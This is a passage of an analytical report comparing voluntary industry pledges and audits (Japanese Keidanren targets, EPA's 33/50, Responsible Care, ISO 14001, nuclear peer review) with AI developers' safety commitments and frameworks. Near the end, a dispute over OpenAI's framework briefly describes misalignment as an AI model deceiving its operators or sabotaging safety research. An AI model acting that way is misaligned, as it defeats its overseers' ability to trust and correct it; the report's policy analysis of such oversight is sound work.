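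The 2008 financial crisis and the 2011 earthquake hit Japanese industry while the targets were in effect. Akimoto and colleagues estimated what 44 of the associations would have achieved if production had followed its earlier path. Of the 14 that had met absolute targets, 12 would still have met them, but the steel and industrial machinery associations would have missed theirs. The four associations that had missed intensity targets would all have met them.

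It is less clear how many targets required more than business as usual. Akimoto and colleagues compared the targets of seven industries with the energy use or emissions each would have had at its actual production if its efficiency had stayed at the 1997 level. The cement industry's target equaled this baseline, so it required no improvement. The machine-tool makers' two targets were 3% and 6% below the baseline, and the other five industries' targets were 9% to 17% below.

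By this test, most of these targets required some effort. But the test makes targets look harder than they were, because efficiency usually improves as companies replace old equipment. Akimoto and colleagues acknowledged that a realistic baseline would need detailed cost data for each industry. They concluded that Japanese companies had made large efforts, partly because the country was already efficient and further cuts were expensive. Kiko Network disagreed, arguing that industries had picked whichever measure gave them an easier target, and objected that Keidanren did not disclose the basis for the target levels. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell who is right about a particular industry.

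Government committees reviewed the associations' results every year, and Keidanren also had a third-party evaluation committee. In 2012 the third-party committee interviewed 16 industries about the next plan, according to Japan for Sustainability's *Keidanren Releases Third-party Evaluations on Low Carbon Society Plan* (2013). It found that they had largely fulfilled their responsibility to explain their targets and why these represented their utmost efforts. This review resembled target validation but had no fixed criteria, such as a minimum yearly cut. Finding that an industry has explained its target does not establish that the target was the most it could do.

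Together, 34 industries emitted 10.1% less carbon dioxide in the financial year 2011 than in 1990, according to Japan for Sustainability's *Japan Business Federation Releases 2012 Follow-Up Report on Keidanren Voluntary Action Plan* (2013). The recession accounts for some of that reduction, but an auditor could not tell how much from the emissions total alone.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including lead, mercury and the solvent toluene, by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. Companies that joined could also set their own goals, and they faced no penalty for missing them or dropping out. The programme is a useful comparison, although it did not involve third-party verification. Companies reported their own data, and no outside party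 checked it.

National releases had fallen by half by 1994, a year early. In the programme's final record, EPA (1999) compared the companies that joined with those that did not (releases are in millions of pounds):

| Group | Companies | 1988 | 1990 | 1995 | Change, 1988–1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined and met their own pledge | 593 | 675 | 526 | 182 | −73% |
| Joined and missed their own pledge | 186 | 104 | 88 | 89 | −14% |
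| Joined without a pledge EPA could measure against 1988 | 515 | 156 | 129 | 66 | −58% |
| Did not join | 8,873 | 562 | 522 | 335 | −40% |

Companies that joined the programme cut their releases by 64% overall, compared with 40% for the rest, but part of that difference arose before the programme existed. By 1990, the companies that joined had already cut their releases by more than 20%, and the others by only 7%. The 779 companies with measurable pledges promised to cut 370 million pounds, and by 1990 they had already cut 164 million pounds, or 44% of what they promised.

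*Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008) lists further reasons for doubt. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required companies to stop making them by 1996. One of the two accounted for a fifth of the total reduction up to 1996, although the other 15 chemicals also reached the 50% goal. Companies also expected new air pollution rules to cover the chemicals. They could lower their reported releases by recycling more, because the programme did not count material sent away for recycling.

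Economists have tried to separate the programme's effect from all this, and two of the best-known papers disagree. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry, adjusting for companies' choice of whether to join and for other differences between them. They found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases from 1991 to 1993. It also lowered companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profits.

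Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, looked at companies in 19 industry groups from 1991 to 1995 and attributed the decline to a trend independent of the programme. (This is Neha Khanna, not the Madhu Khanna who worked on the earlier paper.) According to Bi and Khanna, the earlier result disappears when researchers account for the cuts companies made before the programme began and for changes that affected every company in a given year. For instance, if the whole industry adopts a new solvent in 1992, every company's releases fall that year, and researchers who don't account for this may attribute the drop to the programme.

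Later studies did not settle the question, partly because it is hard to decide who took part. EPA counted a company as a participant even if only one of its plants had joined, and Bi and Khanna found that only 1,033 of the 5,832 plants belonging to participating companies had joined. If most of the plants counted as participants did nothing special, a real effect will look smaller than it was. The published version of their work, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), reported that releases fell significantly faster among participants, and that the effect was weaker in company-level data.

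Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, also used data on individual plants (2,034 of them) and again found no effect. However, they compared plants that had joined the programme to others at the same companies. Head offices may have pushed all their plants to cut releases after some joined, which this comparison would miss.

Some evidence suggests that the programme changed what plants did. In a sample of about 12,000 plants, participants adopted more ways of preventing and treating pollution while the programme ran, according to *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*. After it ended, they kept higher adoption rates for recycling, recovery and treatment, but not for preventing pollution at its source. A modest effect on the plants that joined seems plausible, but most of the headline 55% cut probably had other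 causes.

Both sides accept that the companies released 672 million pounds in 1995, but they disagree about how much the companies would have released without the programme. Even a perfect audit of the release data would not have resolved this dispute, because that amount cannot be measured directly. To estimate it, researchers need data on companies that made no pledge and data from several years before the pledge. The United States had both because its Toxics Release Inventory, a public register, required companies to report whether or not they joined the programme. Most voluntary schemes collect data only from members, and only after they join.

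### What the threat of regulation adds

Japanese industry embraced the Keidanren plan partly to show cooperation while avoiding mandatory rules, according to Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, which draws on case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan. Companies seemed to keep to their targets because they had a close relationship with Keidanren, felt a sense of social responsibility, and faced a possible carbon tax or a trading scheme with a fixed limit on emissions.

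Similar motives appeared in the other two cases. Khanna and Damon found that companies had strong incentives to join 33/50 because joining might help them avoid legal liability and the cost of complying with mandatory rules. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) found evidence that companies were also trying to deter consumer boycotts. Food Politics pointed out that a visible failure to meet the calorie pledge would be evidence for regulation.

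In a 1995 climate declaration, German industry associations promised to cut fuel use by up to 20% from its 1987 level by 2005, with no government incentive or threat of regulation. They had met most of these commitments by 2000. In the cement industry, the only one with enough historical data to test, fuel efficiency improved at about the same yearly rate as over the previous two decades. The associations then tightened their goals under government pressure, to avoid mandatory requirements.

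In Denmark, the government refunded almost all of an energy tax to heavy users that signed an efficiency agreement, and companies that broke the agreement had to repay the refund in full. Studies of the Danish agreements found savings of 2% to 8%, though the upper figure comes from a small sample. The Danish, British and Japanese schemes had the strongest incentives and the largest effects of the energy programmes in the case studies, but even those effects were below 10%, and about 5% was typical. Incentives raised the overall effect mainly by bringing in companies that would otherwise have stayed out.

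These comparisons may understate the effect of a threat. If a government threatens to regulate a whole industry, companies that never signed the pledge also have a reason to cut. A researcher who compares them with the signers will then find little difference, even if the threat worked on both groups.

A pledge can also weaken the threat of regulation behind it. Kiko Network complained that Keidanren used its own plan to argue against effective climate policies in Japan. If politicians accept that argument, companies have less to fear from missing their targets. *Resources* concludes that voluntary programmes make sense when the case for mandatory rules is unclear or the rules will take years to introduce, but are hard to defend when the public wants a major change in behaviour.

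### Why companies pick targets they expect to reach

A company knows much more than outsiders do about its future results. Suppose its managers have already ordered new equipment and expect emissions to fall by 15%, give or take 5 points. They would probably miss a 20% target, but they could promise a 10% cut and almost certainly achieve it without doing anything further. Outsiders don't know about the equipment and may give the company nearly as much credit for the lower figure. Measuring from a past baseline makes the target even easier to meet, because the company can count cuts it has already made.

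All of these schemes show signs of easy targets. The food companies cut four times as many calories by 2012 as they had promised for 2015. Of the 84 Japanese associations that met their targets, 33 achieved at least 150% of what they had aimed for. German industry met most of its commitments five years early. *The Impact of Carbon Targets* (Sun, Jia and Oliva, 2025) cites research showing that companies have reached many validated climate targets within the year of approval.

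Beating a target by a wide margin does not prove that the target was easy, though. A recession can reduce sales or emissions that managers expected to rise. Some companies may also have worked harder than they promised to. The 593 companies that met their 33/50 pledges had promised to cut their releases by 47% and actually cut them by 73%, but economists still disagree about whether the programme contributed to that reduction.

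Many companies also missed targets they had written themselves. The failure rate was 26% among the Japanese associations and 24% among the 33/50 companies with measurable pledges. These companies either misjudged what they could do or chose targets that carried a real risk of failure. Japan's power companies, for example, aimed for a carbon intensity 9% below the 1997 level and ended up 5% above it, after the 2011 earthquake disrupted the country's electricity supply. The 186 companies that missed their 33/50 pledges had promised to cut their releases by about half, but their releases rose by 1% while the programme ran.

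Harder targets may lead to better results. According to EPOnline's *Study* (2008), Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes and found disappointing results, which they connected to weak goals. Darnall said that companies outside a programme may have stronger goals than its members, and that specific, challenging goals improve performance. This is encouraging for schemes in which an outsider sets a minimum level of ambition, but companies that accept hard goals may be the ones that already know how to meet them.

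## What does an audit achieve when it checks practices instead of results?

A company can add up its carbon dioxide emissions every year, but it can't measure its safety by counting explosions or reactor meltdowns, because most companies never have one. An auditor who waited for an accident might have nothing to check for decades. Some schemes therefore have the auditor check how a company manages its risks, for example whether it trains its staff, inspects its equipment and investigates near misses. Congress took this approach when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, adding a programme aimed at the internal management of large chemical plants to reduce the risk of catastrophic accidents (Coglianese and Nash, 2006, *Management-Based Strategies*). AI developers are in a similar position, so annual procedural reviews of their safety frameworks also check practices.

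Audits of practices are useful only if better practices lead to better results. The chemical industry is a good place to test this because researchers can compare what companies promised to do with their air emissions.

### Responsible Care and the companies that joined

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so accidents at careless companies hurt the reputations of careful ones. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in the late 1980s by creating Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join.

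*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes Responsible Care, the Chemical Manufacturers Association's self-regulation program. Members adopted ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but no required results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one.

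A scheme like this can fail because companies join without making the effort (moral hazard) or because it attracts the wrong companies in the first place (adverse selection). Suppose membership is worth $1 million a year to a heavy polluter, because it calms regulators and neighbours, but only $200,000 to a clean company that already has a good name. If writing the required procedures costs either company $300,000, the polluter joins and the clean company stays out, so the members end up dirtier than the rest of the industry. An outside audit that only confirms the procedures exist won't change this. The audit would have to force the polluter to spend, say, $2 million on filters.

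King and Lenox tested for both problems with the Toxics Release Inventory, the public register that evaluations of the 33/50 programme also relied on. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a fairly harmless one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated the normal emissions for a plant of each size and line of business, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

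In 1990, Responsible Care's members polluted more than other companies in the same line of business, and they tended to work in dirtier lines of business. They were also larger and better known, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. There was no sign of more polluters rushing to join after 1990 or of clean companies leaving.

Members' scores then improved more slowly than non-members'. The difference was about a tenth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. They were therefore cautious about concluding that membership made companies worse, but more confident that it had not made them better. After 1990, non-members sped up their yearly cuts in toxic emissions by about 11 percentage points, and members by only about 2. King and Lenox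 suggested that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could have pointed to a large reduction that the programme had not caused.

### Pollution and accidents went different ways

Later researchers tried harder to separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joined. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used the circumstances of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. For instance, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical more likely to join Responsible Care, but it would give the company no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana. A difference in the Louisiana plant's emissions is then more plausibly due to membership.

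By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline. The exact figure is less certain. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and found in a simple comparison that members' pollution per employee was about 20% higher than non-members'. Correcting for who joined reduced the gap to between 3% and 5%, which was not statistically significant, so most of the difference in that sample came from adverse selection. Neither version supports the claim that Responsible Care reduced pollution.

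The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction. Matching members with similar non-members lowered the estimate to 0.66 per 100 plants. Even the smaller effect would save $180 million a year. The gap between the estimates is a reason not to rely on the larger one, but both indicate fewer accidents.

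One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while neighbours bear much of the harm from toxic emissions. Managers who already want to avoid explosions can follow a code's instructions for doing so. The same code does little to reduce emissions if managers would rather not pay for the reductions.

The programme also seems to have achieved the industry's original aim of protecting its reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one company's accident did more harm to other chemical companies after a major industry crisis, and that this harm shrank once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. Companies got some protection from each other's accidents while members were cutting pollution no faster than non-members.

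### What compulsory certification changed

Critics had long complained that nobody outside the industry checked the members. In 1992, the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, phoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies they were supposed to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. In 1996, the association introduced reviews by people from other chemical companies, who did not look for broken rules or measure emissions. When the campaigners repeated their survey two years later, just 25% of plants were willing and able to provide the information.

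The association then required every member to pass an audit of its headquarters and plants by an accredited independent firm between 2005 and 2007, and to renew this certification every three years. In a 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado expected this to reduce members' emissions, because companies would find it harder to join and do nothing.

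The change made a good test because it affected all members at about the same time and did not affect non-members. If certification worked, members' emissions should have fallen faster after 2005 relative to non-members' emissions. In the final version of the study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) applied this test to 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) applied the same test to 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

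Both studies could have missed a small benefit, particularly the one on accidents, which are so rare that estimates are imprecise. But what the auditors checked explains much of the result. They certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress towards them, and the programme still required no particular level of emissions. The heavy polluter in the example above would therefore keep its membership after paying for slightly better paperwork.

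The programme also had less left to add, as laws and regulations covered 13% of the activities that Responsible Care required in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Li and colleagues found in their draft that members no longer had a significant advantage on accidents from 1995 to 2010. The early gains may have come from the first companies to join, or other companies may have caught up.

### ISO 14001 and certificates on paper

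The association had modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization published in 1996. To earn an ISO 14001 certificate, a plant must review its environmental practices, carry out a plan for managing them, assign responsibilities and have a way to correct problems. Any company may apply, even one that often breaks the law. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* puts the initial cost at $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant, including the outside audit.

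Their results were more encouraging than those for Responsible Care. In a sample of about 3,700 American plants, certified plants spent less time in breach of air pollution rules than they would have without the certificate. A second study, *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), looked at over 3,000 plants and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than the others. Both results held after the researchers accounted for plants' earlier compliance records and for companies' choice of whether to apply.

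Potoski and Prakash suggested why checking practices might help companies follow environmental rules. Some companies break the rules deliberately, and an outside auditor may discourage them. Others break them by accident, for example because nobody at the plant has noticed that a permit requires a new filter. A system that makes someone responsible for tracking permits can fix these accidental violations even if the auditor never measures pollution.

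The wider literature is large but much of it is weak. Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017), in *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, reviewed 94 studies published between 1996 and 2015. The share reporting an improvement depended on the subject:

| Subject | Studies | Studies that found an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with environmental law | 14 | 14 |
| Image and relations with outsiders | 22 | 20 |
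| Use of energy and resources | 13 | 12 |
| Waste | 19 | 16 |
| Air pollution | 16 | 10 |
| Water pollution | 6 | 2 |

About 81% of the 94 studies measured environmental impact by asking people for their impressions, and only 14% used pollution databases. Most respondents were environmental managers, who often run the certified system themselves and have reason to say it works. Only 17% of the studies addressed the possibility of flattering answers. The weakest results were for air and water pollution. Companies save money by reducing energy use and waste, so they have their own reasons to do it, much as chemical companies had their own reasons to prevent explosions.

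Eleven of the studies found companies that had adopted the standard superficially. Managers wanted the certificate for customers or the company's image, so they produced the documents and left daily work much as it was. Boiral and colleagues linked this to the fact that certification auditors mainly verify documents. Companies that sought certification for internal reasons tended to make more use of it than those responding to outside pressure, although the studies disagreed about the effect of that pressure.

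The benefits also vary by company and country. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) studied American makers of transport equipment and concluded that the standard might reduce on-site pollution at large companies. It recommended other incentives or regulation for small companies and for off-site pollution. *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) compared countries and found that the standard's effectiveness depends on how strict a country's own regulations are.

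Selection may partly explain why a similar certificate appears to have worked for ISO 14001 but not for Responsible Care. Plants know that an ISO 14001 certificate requires an audit, which deters some that would struggle to pass. The chemical association, by contrast, imposed its audit on companies that had joined when there was none. If selection did play a part, some of the apparent benefit of ISO 14001 comes from better-run plants being more likely to apply, even though the researchers tried to correct for this.

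### Peer review at nuclear plants

American nuclear operators set up a more demanding scheme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other operators evaluates each plant. The team watches control-room crews, follows maintenance jobs and interviews plant staff. It compares what it sees with the industry's best practice, which is usually well above the legal minimum.

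INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the chief executives of the member companies, so an executive whose plant does badly has to face peers who know it. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the operators' mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets them. The operators jointly own that insurer, so they help pay for one another's accidents.

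The scheme also has a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a member. The commission carried out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. They cite Joseph Rees, who wrote a 1994 book about INPO, as calling the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

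Rees judged that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. That judgement is plausible, but nobody can test it the way economists tested Responsible Care, because all the American operators joined and there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where almost every company adopts a programme at the same time.

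The evidence can't separate INPO's contribution from other changes after Three Mile Island. The commission tightened its own rules, operators gained experience with reactors that had been new in the 1970s, and better-run plants earned more because they spent more days producing electricity. The evidence also gives little indication of how peer review would perform among fierce competitors with no regulator backing it. The nuclear industry was unusual in having few companies and regulation that limited competition between them, which made it easier for them to share what they learned.

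### Counting shutdowns in place of meltdowns

An accident-free record is weak evidence of safety, even for a whole industry. A country with 100 reactors, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, would have a 37% chance of going ten years without one (0.999^1000).

INPO and the regulator track what engineers call precursors, which are events that can lead to an accident and are more frequent than accidents. The best known is the unplanned shutdown, or scram, in which the reactor stops because a reading has moved outside its safe range. If each of the 100 reactors had five a year, a fall in the total from 500 to 250 would be obvious within a year, since chance alone would usually move it by only about 20 or 30. The actual number of unplanned shutdowns per American reactor fell from several a year in the early 1980s to fewer than one.

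The connection with accidents is another simple product:

accidents per year = precursors per year × chance that a precursor becomes an accident

With five shutdowns a year and a 1 in 50,000 chance that each one ends in a serious accident, the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000. Cutting the shutdowns to one a year reduces the risk to 1 in 50,000, but only if the chance of an accident per shutdown stays the same. If the operator neglects its backup pumps and each shutdown becomes five times as likely to end in a serious accident, the number of shutdowns falls by 80% but the yearly risk is still 1 in 10,000. Operators might also keep a reactor running when they should shut it down, because a shutdown would count against them. INPO therefore also tracks other measures, including whether backup safety systems are available.

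Three Mile Island illustrates both factors. The accident began with an unplanned shutdown that plants handled routinely. Then a relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators worked out the problem in time. The crew at Three Mile Island never received that warning. Spreading such warnings became one of INPO's main jobs, and it may prevent accidents in a way that ratings do not.

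Precursors are useful in nuclear power because engineers can trace the steps from a lost pump to a damaged core and estimate how likely each step is. If a count has no such connection to the disaster, a company can improve it without reducing the danger. This is a serious problem for anyone proposing a proxy for AI risk.

### When checking practices changed conduct

The most obvious difference between INPO and Responsible Care is that someone could punish a bad nuclear operator. King and Lenox proposed that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge a company's performance. Trade associations are poor enforcers, partly because competition law limits how far companies can penalise one another. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King similarly wrote that effective programmes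 need pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, as well as impartial checks and a way to revise the rules.

Responsible Care introduced independent checks in 2005, but neither emissions nor accidents changed measurably. Independence is therefore not enough if the auditor only has to confirm that a management system exists. However, ISO 14001 seems to have produced some improvement with weak penalties, so a regulator's threat may not always be necessary. The standard helps most where a company breaks rules out of ignorance or would save money by improving. The case for real penalties is much stronger where good conduct is expensive and the harm falls on others.

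The form of the verdict probably matters too. The best and worst members get the same certificate, and King and Lenox warned that a shared standard can be a "smoke screen" that hides the differences between companies. INPO's five grades let executives and insurers see which members are behind. No study isolates the effect of grading, but grades at least give a company that has already passed a reason to keep improving.

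## What have AI developers promised, and have they kept it?

AI developers have made some safety promises jointly to governments and others individually in their safety frameworks. The leading companies have a fair record on promises that outsiders can easily observe, such as reporting a model's abilities and limits. Outsiders know much less about promises that companies carry out in private, such as protecting model weights from theft. Several companies have also weakened their most demanding promise, to stop if the risk became too high.

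### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The remaining commitments were to provide ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

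Fortune (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Eight more companies joined in September 2023. The White House described the commitments as a bridge to government action (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

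The commitments covered only some models. The July version applied to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then on the market, so a company could release a weaker model without the commitments applying to it. When the second group of companies joined, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. A company's next improvement was then covered, even if it was far behind other companies' best models.

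*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the companies had kept their promises. The commitments didn't specify what would count as fulfilling them, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, they split the commitment on societal risks into four indicators, including whether the company advances AI safety research and whether it takes steps to protect children.

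The researchers then looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024, such as research papers, blog posts and safety frameworks. They used an AI search tool to supplement their own reading. A company got one point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses, so each company had some control over its own score.

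OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Wang and colleagues reported an average of 52% in the published version. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to score higher, and Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, where companies averaged 17%. It covered three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Together, the 16 companies earned about eight of 48 possible points. All of those points went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while the other 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

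A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. Wang and colleagues also pointed out that some signatories largely don't develop models, so a promise to protect unreleased weights hardly applied to them. Conversely, a company could earn a point by describing a programme that works badly, because nobody inspected the programme.

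The scores also can't show what the commitments changed. The automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed, so companies could get credit for work already under way. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* likewise found it unclear whether the companies had acted only because of the pledge. Google and Salesforce had published updates on their progress. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would stick to the commitments, and only some explicitly said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

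### The first safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

The White House commitments did not specify what a company should do if red-teaming revealed a serious danger. Safety frameworks were meant to fill that gap. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical risk. OpenAI promised to release a model only if its risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

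Later that month, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

That commitment was worded as absolute, with no exception for what rivals did. How strict it was in practice depended on where each company set its thresholds and who decided whether a model had crossed them. The cement maker in the first section would have similar freedom if it promised never to exceed a "dangerous" level of emissions but kept the right to define "dangerous".

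It is much easier to check whether a company has published a framework. The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai) both signed the commitments in Seoul. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recorded that Z.ai had no published framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one. These are among the clearest failures to keep a joint promise, because outsiders can confirm them without access to company records.

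### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators across six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. The table leaves out two areas, current harms and governance.

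| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | F | D |
| xAI | F | D− | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | D− |
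| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D− |

The weakest area across the industry was "existential safety," the institute's term for how well a company has prepared for systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

The index resembles an adequacy review more than a compliance review, so a company that kept every promise could still get a poor grade. The experts did not use fixed weights for the indicators, so two experts could give different grades based on the same evidence. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D− for their safety frameworks although neither had published one. The institute said these grades largely reflect China's regulations.

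Some indicators also measure a company's relations with the institute. One records whether the company answered the institute's survey, which five of the nine did. Another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 call, organised by the institute, to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A careful developer that disagreed with the call would do worse on that indicator.

The index used news reports and outside safety tests as well as company documents, so its evidence was broader than Wang and colleagues', but it still relied mainly on public information. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it could not independently verify individual company claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. The institute didn't try to assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Both scorecards rank OpenAI, Anthropic and Google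 above Meta, but they draw on much of the same material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate inspections would be.

The reviewers' specific findings are often more useful than the grades. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body could halt a release independently of the executives. xAI had thresholds, including a maximum rate of dishonest answers on a test, but no procedure for how crossing one would affect the decision to release a model. An auditor might confirm that xAI had measured everything correctly and still be unable to say what the company had promised to do about the result.

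### Disputed cases

In October 2024, after the first year of its safety policy, Anthropic reported several lapses in following it. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, used different tests from the provisional ones named in the policy, and run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic said the lapses posed minimal risk, explaining that it had used the extra days to improve the evaluations, that the replacement tests were more accurate, and that its models were still well short of the thresholds.

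The late evaluations were a trivial breach. The missing techniques could have mattered more, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these lapses, especially since most companies that missed their emissions targets did not admit it in their sustainability reports. But Anthropic itself found the lapses, judged how serious they were and chose what to publish, so readers had to trust it that there was nothing worse.

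Google's dispute was about what counts as a release. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available in March 2025, labeled "experimental", and about three weeks later published a model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous safety checks.

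Although there is a reasonable case for letting a company try out a model before it finishes the paperwork, a public release can expose people to the same dangers whatever the company calls it. If the safety information comes three weeks later, outsiders can't use it to object beforehand. A commitment to publish that information before any public access would have left less room for dispute about whether the company kept it.

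OpenAI's dispute was about the wording of its framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as its first to reach the "High" threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore California law. The group read the framework as requiring any model at that level to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against its developer's intentions, such as deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research. It argued that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

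OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber ability with the ability to work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown the second ability. It was confident that it had complied with the law.

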